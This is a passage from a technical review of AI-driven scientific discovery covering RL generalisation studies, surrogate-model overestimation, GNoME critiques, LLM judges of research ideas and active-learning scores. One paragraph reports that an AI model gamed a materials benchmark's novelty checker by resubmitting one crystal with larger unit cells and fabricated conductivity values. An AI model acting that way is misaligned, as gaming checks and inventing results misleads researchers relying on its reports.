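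Random hints worked better than the two hints, out of five candidates, that had raised the success rate most. This suggests that variety mattered more than hint quality, and the gains from rewarding varied hidden states also suggest this. On one geometry problem, the model trained with hints found the answer in 6 of 32 attempts by using the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners. The ordinarily trained model used the formula once and never reached the answer.

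Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence of more efficient exploration but little evidence of discovery. When they allowed the model many attempts, they compared it with an ordinarily trained model instead of the base model, which might have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

### Three kinds of generalisation

A model that learns a new method in training may still be unable to go beyond it. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested three kinds of generalisation, which they adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity:

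- *Exploratory* generalisation applies a familiar method to a harder case. For example, the model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
- *Compositional* generalisation combines methods that the model learned separately. It might train on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, and then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
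- *Transformative* generalisation requires a different method. The model trains on counting the five-letter words that a small stock of letters allows, which it can do case by case. It then has to count the words of length $n$ from three letters with $n-1$ copies of each. The quick solution is to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems for each test, and its exploratory generalisation often improved. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. But when the model trained on the four easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, its accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

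Compositional generalisation improved little, even when the model had become good at both parts. On transformative problems, accuracy after training was often 0%. The one notable gain was 10 points, and in that case the model still used the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy on the familiar kind by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative kind from 70% to about 40%.

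DELTA gave a more encouraging result for combining skills. After separate training on several kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, a model wrote correct programs for 60% to 70% of tasks that combined two kinds, up from almost none before training. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can join modules without inventing a new line of reasoning. But the model also stayed near zero on their transformative tests, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

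The low transformative scores reflect prediction without feedback, because the model was never rewarded for using the unfamiliar method. They show that practice with one method does not produce another. The tests don't show whether the model could find the unfamiliar method by trial if its training included problems that needed it.

### A method that disappears under shift

Sometimes a model's learned method would still work on new problems, but the model stops using it. Pang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* with a puzzle about strings of digits. The model receives a function's code and one of its outputs, and must find several inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function gives the absolute difference between each digit and the next, comparing the last digit with the first. For the output 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are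 all correct.

A model can solve such puzzles by *derivation*, using the function to work out what the digits must be, or by *enumeration*, guessing whole strings and checking them. There are a million six-digit strings. In the example, however, once the model has chosen the first digit, each later digit has at most two possible values, so at most $10 \times 2^5 = 320$ strings remain. Comparing the last digit with the first rules out more.

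Pang and Wang trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 18 functions, always with outputs of four to six digits and a request for two answers. It scored about 91% on six other functions of the same kind. They used another language model to classify the solutions, and it classified 85% of them as containing derivation. Its labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 96 of 100 solutions.

Four harder versions of the test required more answers, longer outputs, both together, or functions whose output has a different length from the input. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was a request for three to six answers. In the other three tests, derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy was 6% on the functions that change the length, which were the largest shift. In most failures, the model guessed strings until it ran out of tokens.

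The model could clearly use derivation, and its rewards in training came from solving the puzzles properly. Its hidden states suggest that it chose a method out of habit. Before the model had written any analysis of the function, Pang and Wang could predict from these states, better than chance, whether it would derive or enumerate.

To fix this, they gave half of the training puzzles a single correct answer, such as undoing a function that reverses a string and adds 1 to every digit. These puzzles are less like the test, which always asks for several answers. Yet on the functions that change the length, derivation rose from 48% to 92% and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two more pairs of runs and a new set of functions gave similar results. Adding more functions with several answers did not help, so greater variety in the training puzzles does not explain the improvement.

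Pang and Wang explain the effect by how the final reward gives credit to each step. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the model will eventually succeed, given what it has written up to token $t$. They show that the advantage of the next token is

$$A_t = p_{t+1} - p_t,$$

and that GRPO gives the same credit on average when groups are large. A deduction that raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% therefore earns 0.4, while rejecting one guess out of a million earns almost nothing. When only one string is correct, guessing hardly ever pays, so the difference in credit between the two methods is larger.

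The recovery was only partial, since the model now chose the right method on nine out of ten puzzles but still got three-quarters of the requested answers wrong. Raising the share of one-answer puzzles to 75% increased derivation further but lowered accuracy. In a sample of 128 problems on which models trained on different mixtures disagreed, the model trained on the 75% mixture made mistakes in carrying out the method, such as faulty arithmetic, in 33% of its solutions, compared with 24% for the equal mixture. It also had less practice at finding several answers to one puzzle.

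The main results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the puzzles were at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the familiar kind of puzzle after training, while a newer 4-billion-parameter model reached 98% within 20 steps. It is unknown how often stronger models abandon a good method in this way.

### Why the results conflict

The type of reward explains much of the conflict. In the DELTA experiments, the same model failed on a set of puzzles when trained with a pass/fail reward but mastered them after a period of partial credit. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested, and those that Zhou trained, were rewarded for correct final answers, so they had nothing to learn from on problems that the base model never solved.

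The choice of tasks also matters. DELTA's model trained on a single family of 742 puzzles, 48 at a time, so it worked on each puzzle about 29 times during the 450 steps before its breakthrough. Zhou's runs had 1,000 steps of 256 problems each. If a family of the same size had made up 1% of those problems, the model would have worked on each puzzle only three or four times. A model trained on a mixed set can therefore miss a discovery that it would make in a longer or narrower run.

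Finally, whether a solution counts as a discovery depends on how many attempts and tokens the base model is given. If the base model solves a problem about once in 100 attempts, a test with eight attempts will probably miss this, and solving the problem after reinforcement learning will look like a new ability. A test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly show that the base model could already solve it. A short token limit can also make a base model seem unable to solve problems that it could finish with more tokens.

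A clearer test would start with several families of problems that a base model cannot solve in 10,000 attempts, even with plenty of tokens for each attempt. Researchers would train copies of the model with pass/fail rewards and with partial credit, on each family alone and on a mixture. If the model succeeded only with partial credit, the obstacle would be the lack of signal from pass/fail rewards. If it also needed to train on one family at a time, diluting the training across families would be part of the problem. Researchers could then add feedback on problems that need a different method, to see whether trial and error can produce the transformative step that practice with the old method did not.

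The models in these comparisons had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer, far smaller than the leading models. Leading models proved theorems in 2026 that show they can find solutions nobody had written down, but attributing this to reinforcement learning would require comparing them with their base models. TTT-Discover beat independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model than any in these comparisons, but much of its lead came from its archive of earlier solutions, so the result is better evidence for the whole search method than for reinforcement learning alone.

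## What can stand in for a test when testing is slow or costly?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative. No program can establish that a new drug works in the way that a computer can check thousands of answers to a mathematics problem in an hour. Much laboratory science has the same difficulty, so a search there can test only a few of the thousands or millions of candidates it could generate. Researchers often use a *surrogate model*, a learned predictor that replaces a costly experiment, or a language model acting as a judge to choose which ones to test. Either model has to predict the value of unfamiliar candidates, and the search tends to pick those whose value the model overestimates most.

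### How a search finds its model's errors

Suppose a chemist wants to find the oven setting that gives the highest yield. The true yield at setting $x$ is $10x - x^2$, which peaks at 25 when $x = 5$, but the chemist has measured only settings between 0 and 4. A ReLU network fits these measurements well. Beyond 4, it continues in a straight line, as the networks trained on $x^2$ did. The line's slope is 2, the same as the true curve's slope at $x = 4$.

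| Oven setting | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True yield | 21 | 24 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| Predicted yield | 21 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 36 |

If the dial runs from 0 to 10, a program that maximises the predicted yield will choose 10, where the actual yield is zero. The network's error averages 7.2 over the whole dial but reaches its maximum of 36 at the chosen setting.

Random errors have a similar effect. If 100 candidates are equally good and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking candidate will on average seem 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a million candidates, the average overestimate is 4.9 standard deviations. A more thorough search therefore finds larger overestimates, while candidates that the model underestimates go unnoticed. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025) describes this as a form of reward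 hacking, like the exploits that Oved and colleagues found in scoring programs.

### Why uncertainty changes sign

An upper confidence bound adds uncertainty to the prediction, but someone who has to commit to a design without testing it should usually subtract the uncertainty instead. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, adding twice the uncertainty favoured an input with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 over one with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives scores of −1 and 6, which favours the second input.

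Uncertain options should get a bonus when the searcher will see the outcome, because the searcher can drop a bad option after one trial and keep using a good one. Suppose the current design always yields 8 and a new one will always yield either 2 or 12, with equal probability. Switching permanently without a test gives an average yield of 7. Testing the new design once and then keeping the better one gives an average of 10 from then on.

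The penalty is partly a matter of caution, but even someone who cares only about the average result should apply one. Suppose the true values of many designs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Among designs with a prediction of $m$, the average true value is

$$\frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

When the prediction is 3 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the true value therefore averages 2.4, while for a prediction of 4 with $\sigma = 2$ it averages only 0.8. The predictions of a Bayesian model with accurate beliefs would already include this correction, but an ordinary network's do not, so the searcher has to make it separately.

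### Designing from fixed data

Researchers call the problem of finding the best design from existing data, with no further tests, *offline model-based optimisation*. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate to be pessimistic about the designs that would tempt an optimiser. Their training objective is roughly

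$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x)\big]\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $x$ and $y$ are the designs and measured values in the data, and $x'$ are the designs that an optimiser reaches by starting from the data and climbing the current surrogate. The first term keeps $f$ close to the measurements. The second lowers $f$ at $x'$, with a strength set by $\alpha$. In the oven example, the second term would lower the prediction at 10 until the surrogate no longer predicted a gain from climbing past 4.

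Such a surrogate would avoid the disaster at 10 but also miss the true peak at 5. *ROMO* (2023) reports that conservative methods can find designs better than any in the data when they start from the best known designs. They do less well when some features are fixed and the search has to start from a mediocre design, because it must then go through many unfamiliar designs to reach a good one.

Another option is to subtract an estimate of uncertainty, but the estimate has to be large enough. If the oven model's uncertainty grows by 1.5 for each unit beyond 4, subtracting twice the uncertainty makes the score decrease beyond 4, so the program stops there. If the uncertainty grows by only 0.5, the score keeps rising and the program still chooses 10. An ensemble whose members all continue the same straight line would make this mistake.

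Kim and colleagues divide more recent methods into those that make the surrogate more reliable and those that train a model to generate good designs directly. *Diversity By Design* (2025) adds variety to the objective by matching the proposed designs to a distribution. This is sensible when a team can build several designs, because one error in the surrogate is less likely to ruin them all. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the task as ranking. A surrogate can then overrate every design by the same amount without harm, but the oven model would still fail because it ranks 10 above 5.

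### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The best-known attempt to replace laboratory tests with predictions is GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced that it had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that it predicted to be stable. Neural networks picked out promising structures, and the researchers checked these using density functional theory, a method for calculating energies from quantum mechanics. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The networks stood in for the energy calculations, which in turn stood in for laboratory tests, so the process could detect errors in the networks' predictions but not in the calculations used to check them.

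*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) reports such errors. The two chemists examined 250 entries from a published selection and ten at random from the full database of stable structures, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. In many entries, very similar metals sit in a regular order that a real crystal would be unlikely to have. In one proposed compound, terbium and samarium ions occupy separate sites, although they have the same charge and almost the same radius.

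The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where disorder does not lower the free energy. At 1,000 °C, mixing two kinds of atom equally at random lowers it by $kT\ln 2$, or about 0.076 electronvolts, for every site they share. The ordered crystal is stable only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that, which is unlikely for two such similar ions.

Artificial ordering also makes the structures less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's database, which account for about 34% of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. In a database of experimental structures, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of the structures. Comparing the two databases revealed this systematic error without anyone making a crystal.

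Cheetham and Seshadri also found that all ten random entries had counterparts with known structure types. About 11% of the database's entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which limits the database's practical use. According to Silicon Republic, a DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by all the claims in its paper.

*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME structures with 81,531 formulas in the experimental database. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in the database, but 76.8% had familiar proportions, such as one atom each of three elements. The new combinations are weak evidence of discovery. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements from 80, so at least about 95% of random choices would also be missing from a list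 of 81,531 formulas.

### What laboratories have made

When DeepMind announced GNoME, it reported that other laboratories had already independently made 736 of the predicted structures. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 more recent matches in the experimental database. These matches show that some of the predictions describe real crystals, but not that the predictions led anyone to make them.

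A laboratory test needs a reliable way to read its result. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials and reported dozens of successes. But Widdowson and Kurlin recount that a review of its results concluded that none of the products was new. Most had been misidentified, and the rest were already known.

In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) added another learned model, which estimates from a crystal's composition and structure whether a laboratory could make it. They applied it to GNoME and two other databases, predicted recipes for 16 of the candidates and made seven of those materials in three days. This is encouraging, but they did not try to make a comparison group chosen without the model, so the result does not show how much the model helped.

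Another predictor scored two compounds that laboratories made in 2025 at 0.961 and 0.753, according to *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). Two successes are weak evidence that the predictor works unless we also know how many high-scoring compounds laboratories tried and failed to make. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) still calls existing predictors of this kind unreliable. It recommends training generators to respect chemists' rules about common ingredients and known structures. This would probably produce more crystals that people can make but fewer surprising ones.

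Language models now propose materials too. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models from 2026 searched for crystals that conduct heat well and could insulate layers of a computer chip. They found more than 500 whose calculated properties met the requirements, but only one came with a recipe that the company judged plausible, and the company is still trying to make it. Another language model graded the recipes against rules written by experts, so some verdicts may be wrong.

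In the same test, Claude Fable 5 exploited the program that judged its submissions. The program checked whether each material was new by comparing its unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout a crystal. In one run, the model submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger blocks. In another, it made up values for thermal conductivity.

### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

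A language model can also judge research ideas, but it learned from what researchers have already written and may therefore prefer what they would have thought of anyway. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to separate whether an idea makes sense from whether researchers are likely to propose it. From 16,068 papers about language models, they extracted 273 recurring methods and concepts, which they call idea atoms. A typical paper combines about three. They then trained two models:

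- The *coherence* model learns which atoms appear together in papers. Its score $C$ for a combination is the average log-probability of its atoms.
- The *availability* model compares a combination with the atoms that each of 39,791 authors has used. Its score is high if a group of authors, and not just one very prolific person, has closely related experience. Unavailability, $U$, is this score with the sign reversed.

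After converting both scores to standard deviations from the average, $z_C$ and $z_U$, the sampler ranks combinations by

$$(1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U.$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, a combination with $z_C = 1$ and $z_U = 2$ scores 1.7 and ranks above a more conventional one with $z_C = 3$ and $z_U = 0$, which scores 0.9. A language model then turns the atoms into a research proposal.

Artiles and colleagues tested the scores by rebuilding the system from papers published before 2025 and ranking all 1,143,135 possible combinations of three atoms. They then counted how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. The table also shows how many of these were new, meaning no earlier paper had contained all three atoms.

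| Weight on unavailability ($\beta$) | Combinations found | Relative to chance | New combinations found | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |

The 35.9-fold figure comes from coherence alone and mostly shows that researchers keep combining the same things, since 733 of the 762 combinations behind it had already appeared in earlier papers. The 3.24-fold figure is more relevant to discovery, though it amounts to 40 new combinations in a list of 10,000. At $\beta = 0.6$ the sampler did little better than chance, and the sampler that generated proposals used $\beta = 0.7$.

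This test also suits its purpose poorly, because if the sampler found excellent ideas that nobody else would have for ten years, none of them would appear in papers from 2025. Artiles and colleagues call the test an early proxy for that reason. An idea may also look unavailable because people tried it, failed and never published the result.

In a small blind comparison, ten raters gave ideas from the sampler and from Claude Opus 4.7 the same average score, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. The sampler's 300 ideas were more varied, with a Vendi Score of 225, compared with 198 when Claude wrote 300 ideas at once and 57 when it wrote them separately. An automated system then ran small experiments on ten ideas from each source, and another language model compared the reports. The sampler's reports had an average rank percentile of 0.63, Claude's 0.57 and the random combinations' 0.30.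 The random combinations were therefore much further behind when judged on experimental results than when judged as ideas.

### Rewarding a change of belief

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for results that change a language model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave it existing datasets and let it choose its own questions. For each hypothesis, it does the following:

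1. It asks the language model several times whether the hypothesis is true.
2. It writes and runs a program that tests the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the result and asks again.
4. It counts the result as a surprise if the model's average belief has moved across 50%.

Suppose eight of ten answers are "true" before the test and none of ten are afterwards. AutoDiscovery starts from a uniform belief and combines both sets of answers, so the average belief falls from 9/12 (75%) to 9/22 (41%), which counts as a surprise. A tree search then uses an upper confidence bound to choose which earlier hypothesis to build on, with surprises as its reward.

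With 500 tests per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with degrees in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the language model rated as surprising, people were surprised by only 11%. However, they rated the hypotheses about equally interesting and about equally useful whichever reward the search used.

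Selecting for surprise can also favour false results. Suppose the model's initial beliefs are all correct and each test has a 5% chance of misleading it. A search of 500 hypotheses will then produce about 25 surprises, all false. Annotators judged 98% of a sample of AutoDiscovery's experiments to be valid and correctly programmed, but a valid experiment can still mislead by chance.

The original system had another fault, which its developers later pointed out. The language model's weights never changed, and AutoDiscovery's prompts for the model's initial belief left out earlier findings. After finding that a drug worked in adults, the system could therefore treat the same result in women, and again in men, as equally surprising. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, by Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), experts judged that earlier findings would have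 been informative for 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

The researchers therefore showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its initial belief. The number of surprises fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53 per run of 200 tests. Using surprise measured this way as the reward did not change how many real surprises the search found. It found 31% more when it also skipped hypotheses that the model had already reconsidered because of earlier results and, to keep the search moving, preferred those least like the ones it had tested. The reward thus came closer to learning progress.

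Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes ten student teams that tried AutoDiscovery in 2026. One team got about 15 leads from real measurements of nuclear reactors. Another got nothing worth pursuing from 24,000 simulated reactor designs, and about half the hypotheses were illogical. The students still had to decide which surprises were discoveries and which were coincidences or faults in the data.

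### How well judges agree with scientists

If language models could judge ideas as scientists do, a search could at least use them to decide what to show people. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, using hypotheses that 26 models generated from the background of recent papers. They asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

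Three language models then rated the same hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of these qualities, so they could account for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle of the scale. Other automatic measures of novelty were close to chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

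A 14-billion-parameter model did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it chose the same hypothesis as the scientist 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, the team found that two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

Nobody had tested these hypotheses, so matching the ratings does not show that a judge can recognise a good idea. The scientists were also more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered them less novel. A judge trained to predict which ideas scientists would adopt could therefore steer a search back to familiar ideas.

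Automated novelty checks can also fail to separate new ideas from old ones. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested several on ideas that researchers later published. Annotators judged 28 of these to be new at the time and 17 to have been done before. One check rejected 27 of the 28 new ideas and all 17 old ones. Two others rejected nothing. The study's own method rejected only two of the new ideas but accepted all 17 old ones. Newer general models do not solve this by themselves. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cites a purpose-built novelty score whose correlation with expert ratings was 0.384, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 0.385.

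### Scores before and after the work

Experts can also misjudge ideas that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, chosen at random within their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results out of ten.

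| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas were initially overrated, and weaker evidence that human ideas are better.

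Judging by the comments, this may be because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished projects saw the results and noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. Six of the AI proposals had also included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusion. For most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its final one.

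These ideas were all about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Newer models may write better proposals, but a more persuasive proposal would also be harder to judge without carrying it out.

### When a learned judge helps

A judge can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. In the earlier search, one material in 10,000 works and each laboratory test costs $1,000. If a judge accepts half of the materials that work and 1% of those that do not, about one accepted material in 200 will work. Testing only the accepted materials therefore cuts the expected cost of finding one that works from $10 million to about $200,000. This partly answers Anandkumar's objection about the haystack.

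The saving lasts only as long as the judge passes no more than 1% of useless materials. If the generator learns to produce whatever the judge passes, useless materials may become as likely to pass as useful ones, and the success rate goes back to one in 10,000. The problem then becomes finding a judge that the generator cannot fool. The risk is greatest when the judge and the generator learned from the same data, because they may make the same errors.

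A stand-in for a test also has to predict the result that matters. GNoME's calculations predict a crystal's energy much better than they predict whether a chemist can make it. Scientists' ratings show what they would like to try, but Si and colleagues' results suggest that these preferences are a poor guide to what will work.

Feedback can correct both kinds of failure. In the oven example, setting 10 would be a disastrous choice if the chemist had to build a factory around it. But it would be a useful single test, because a yield of zero would immediately show that the straight line was wrong. The chemist could then refit the surrogate with that result and use it to choose a better setting.

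Language models can use feedback in this way, though not always well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that when language models chose which biochemical variants to test, their prior knowledge helped on average but was unreliable. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, and they tended to give new data too much weight.

A laboratory can check whether its judge is helping by also testing candidates chosen at random from the same pool. Prein and colleagues made seven of the 16 materials that their method selected. If they had also tried 16 random materials from the same databases and made only one, chance would have been an unlikely explanation for the difference, but if they had made six, the score would have added little. Testing some candidates that the judge ranked low would also show whether it had been rejecting good ones,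 which can't be learned by testing only those it ranked high.

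## Is learnable novelty enough, or must it bear on a goal?

A laboratory that can run only a few tests needs results that bear on its problem, and avoiding noise does not guarantee them. For example, a learner could make real progress at memorising number plates indefinitely without learning anything relevant to the problem. Some researchers therefore build a goal into the search. Others think a fixed goal steers the search away from the steps it needs.

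### Four things to look at

Suppose someone has to guess which of two doors hides a prize, and both doors are equally likely. Before guessing, they can do one of four things:

- reread a note that they know by heart
- toss a fair coin
- open an envelope with a card inside that is equally likely to be red or black and has nothing to do with the doors
- open an envelope that names the right door.

| Measure | Known note | Coin | Colour envelope | Door envelope |
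|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the model | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Learning progress (fall in surprise between two looks) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Diversity (average Vendi Score of ten looks) | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Information about the target | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The entropy of the prediction rules out only the note. The mutual-information score and learning progress also rule out the coin, but they rate the two envelopes equally. Diversity favours the coin if heads and tails count as different results, because the note and the envelopes never change. Describing each result by what it implies about the doors would distinguish the door envelope from the other one, but choosing that description would require already having chosen the goal.

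The more irrelevant facts there are, the more effort the searcher wastes. With 1,000 colour envelopes and one door envelope, a searcher who ranks envelopes by information about the model has no reason to prefer any, and opens an average of 500 colour envelopes before the useful one. If each colour envelope held two independent cards, it would score 2 bits, more than the door envelope, and the searcher would open all 1,000 first.

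### Counting only what improves the predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues build the goal into the score by measuring information about future predictions instead of parameters. The user specifies a target distribution $p_*$, which describes the inputs $x_*$ that the model will have to handle later. The *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, of a trial at $x$ with outcome $y$ is

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_* \mid x_*] - H[y_* \mid x_*, x, y]\big],$$

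the average drop in uncertainty about the answer $y_*$ to a random target input. If the only target is the location of the prize, EPIG gives the last row of the table.

The two kinds of information can differ enormously. In one of the paper's examples, a Gaussian process describes a function on a line, and the user needs predictions only between 0 and 1. If the learner measures the function at 10, 20 and so on up to 100, each measurement gives 0.35 nats of information about the function, or about 3.5 nats in total. But the similarity between two points falls as $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, so all ten measurements give less than $10^{-70}$ nats about the value at any point between 0 and 1. With more measurements, spaced further apart, the total information about the function grows without limit, while the information about the value at any point between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

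The same thing happened in experiments. In a simulated problem with two classes and 100,000 candidate inputs, choosing by BALD gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random, because BALD kept requesting labels for extreme inputs. It did worse as the candidate set grew, since a larger set contains more of these inputs. EPIG did not have this problem. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the candidates included all ten digits. EPIG's lead over BALD was larger there than when all ten digits mattered. EPIG still did well when the researchers drew its target inputs from the candidates instead of the true target distribution. However, the labels still conveyed part of the goal, because the other eight digits were all labelled "neither".

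For classification, labelling the candidate with the highest EPIG minimises the expected logarithmic loss on the target inputs after one more label. This holds only if the model's probabilities are right, and it does not bound the number of labels the learner will need. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies the score to pretrained models for tables without retraining them. It adds a candidate to the model's input with each possible label in turn and measures how far the prediction for a target moves. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change that prediction.

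### Paying for information

Often a searcher also has to earn reward while learning. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, treat finding the best action, $A^*$, as the goal. For each action $a$, let $\Delta(a)$ be the expected regret, and let $g(a)$ be the mutual information between the action's outcome and the identity of $A^*$. *Information-directed sampling* chooses the action, or the random mixture of two actions, with the lowest ratio

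$$\Psi = \frac{\Delta^2}{g}.$$

Suppose one of 100 slot machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra machine pays $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning machine. The extra machine never pays more than 1/2, so it can't be the best, and upper-confidence-bound algorithms and Thompson sampling never play it. They try the ordinary machines one at a time and lose 49.5 on average before they find the winner. But a single play of the extra machine reveals $\theta$. Its ratio of squared expected loss to information gained is 0.21, compared with 17.5 for each of the others, so information-directed sampling plays it first and loses less than 1 in total.

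It also matters that $g$ measures only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer takes their favourite from the selection, which is worth 1 to the shop if it is their favourite overall, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if their third, and so on. Showing everything is therefore always best. But a shop with 1,000 products that also values each nat of information about the customer's tastes at 0.2 will hide the favourites it has already identified to discover the next one, and will keep doing so for about 850 rounds. Information-directed sampling shows every product in every round.

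The guarantee follows from the ratio. If $\Psi$ never exceeds $\lambda$, the expected regret in each round is at most $\sqrt{\lambda g}$. The information gained over all rounds can't exceed $H(A^*)$, the initial entropy of the best action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $T$ square roots is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the sum, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sqrt{\lambda\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

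If rewards vary by at most 1, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of actions. With ten actions equally likely to be best, regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 339, or 0.034 per round.

The user has to supply a finite set of actions, a rule that converts outcomes into rewards, and a prior probability for each possible world. The bound is an average over that prior, so it does not cover a world that the prior excludes. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) describes a version for searchers who value later rewards less, which stops exploring altogether as the weight on future rewards goes to zero.

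### How much exploration a problem requires

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, require no prior. The user instead specifies a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models, each of which predicts the reward and other observations that follow any decision. If $\bar{M}$ is the learner's current estimate, the *decision-estimation coefficient* is

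$$\text{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M}, \bar{M}) = \inf_{p}\,\sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(\pi), \bar{M}(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

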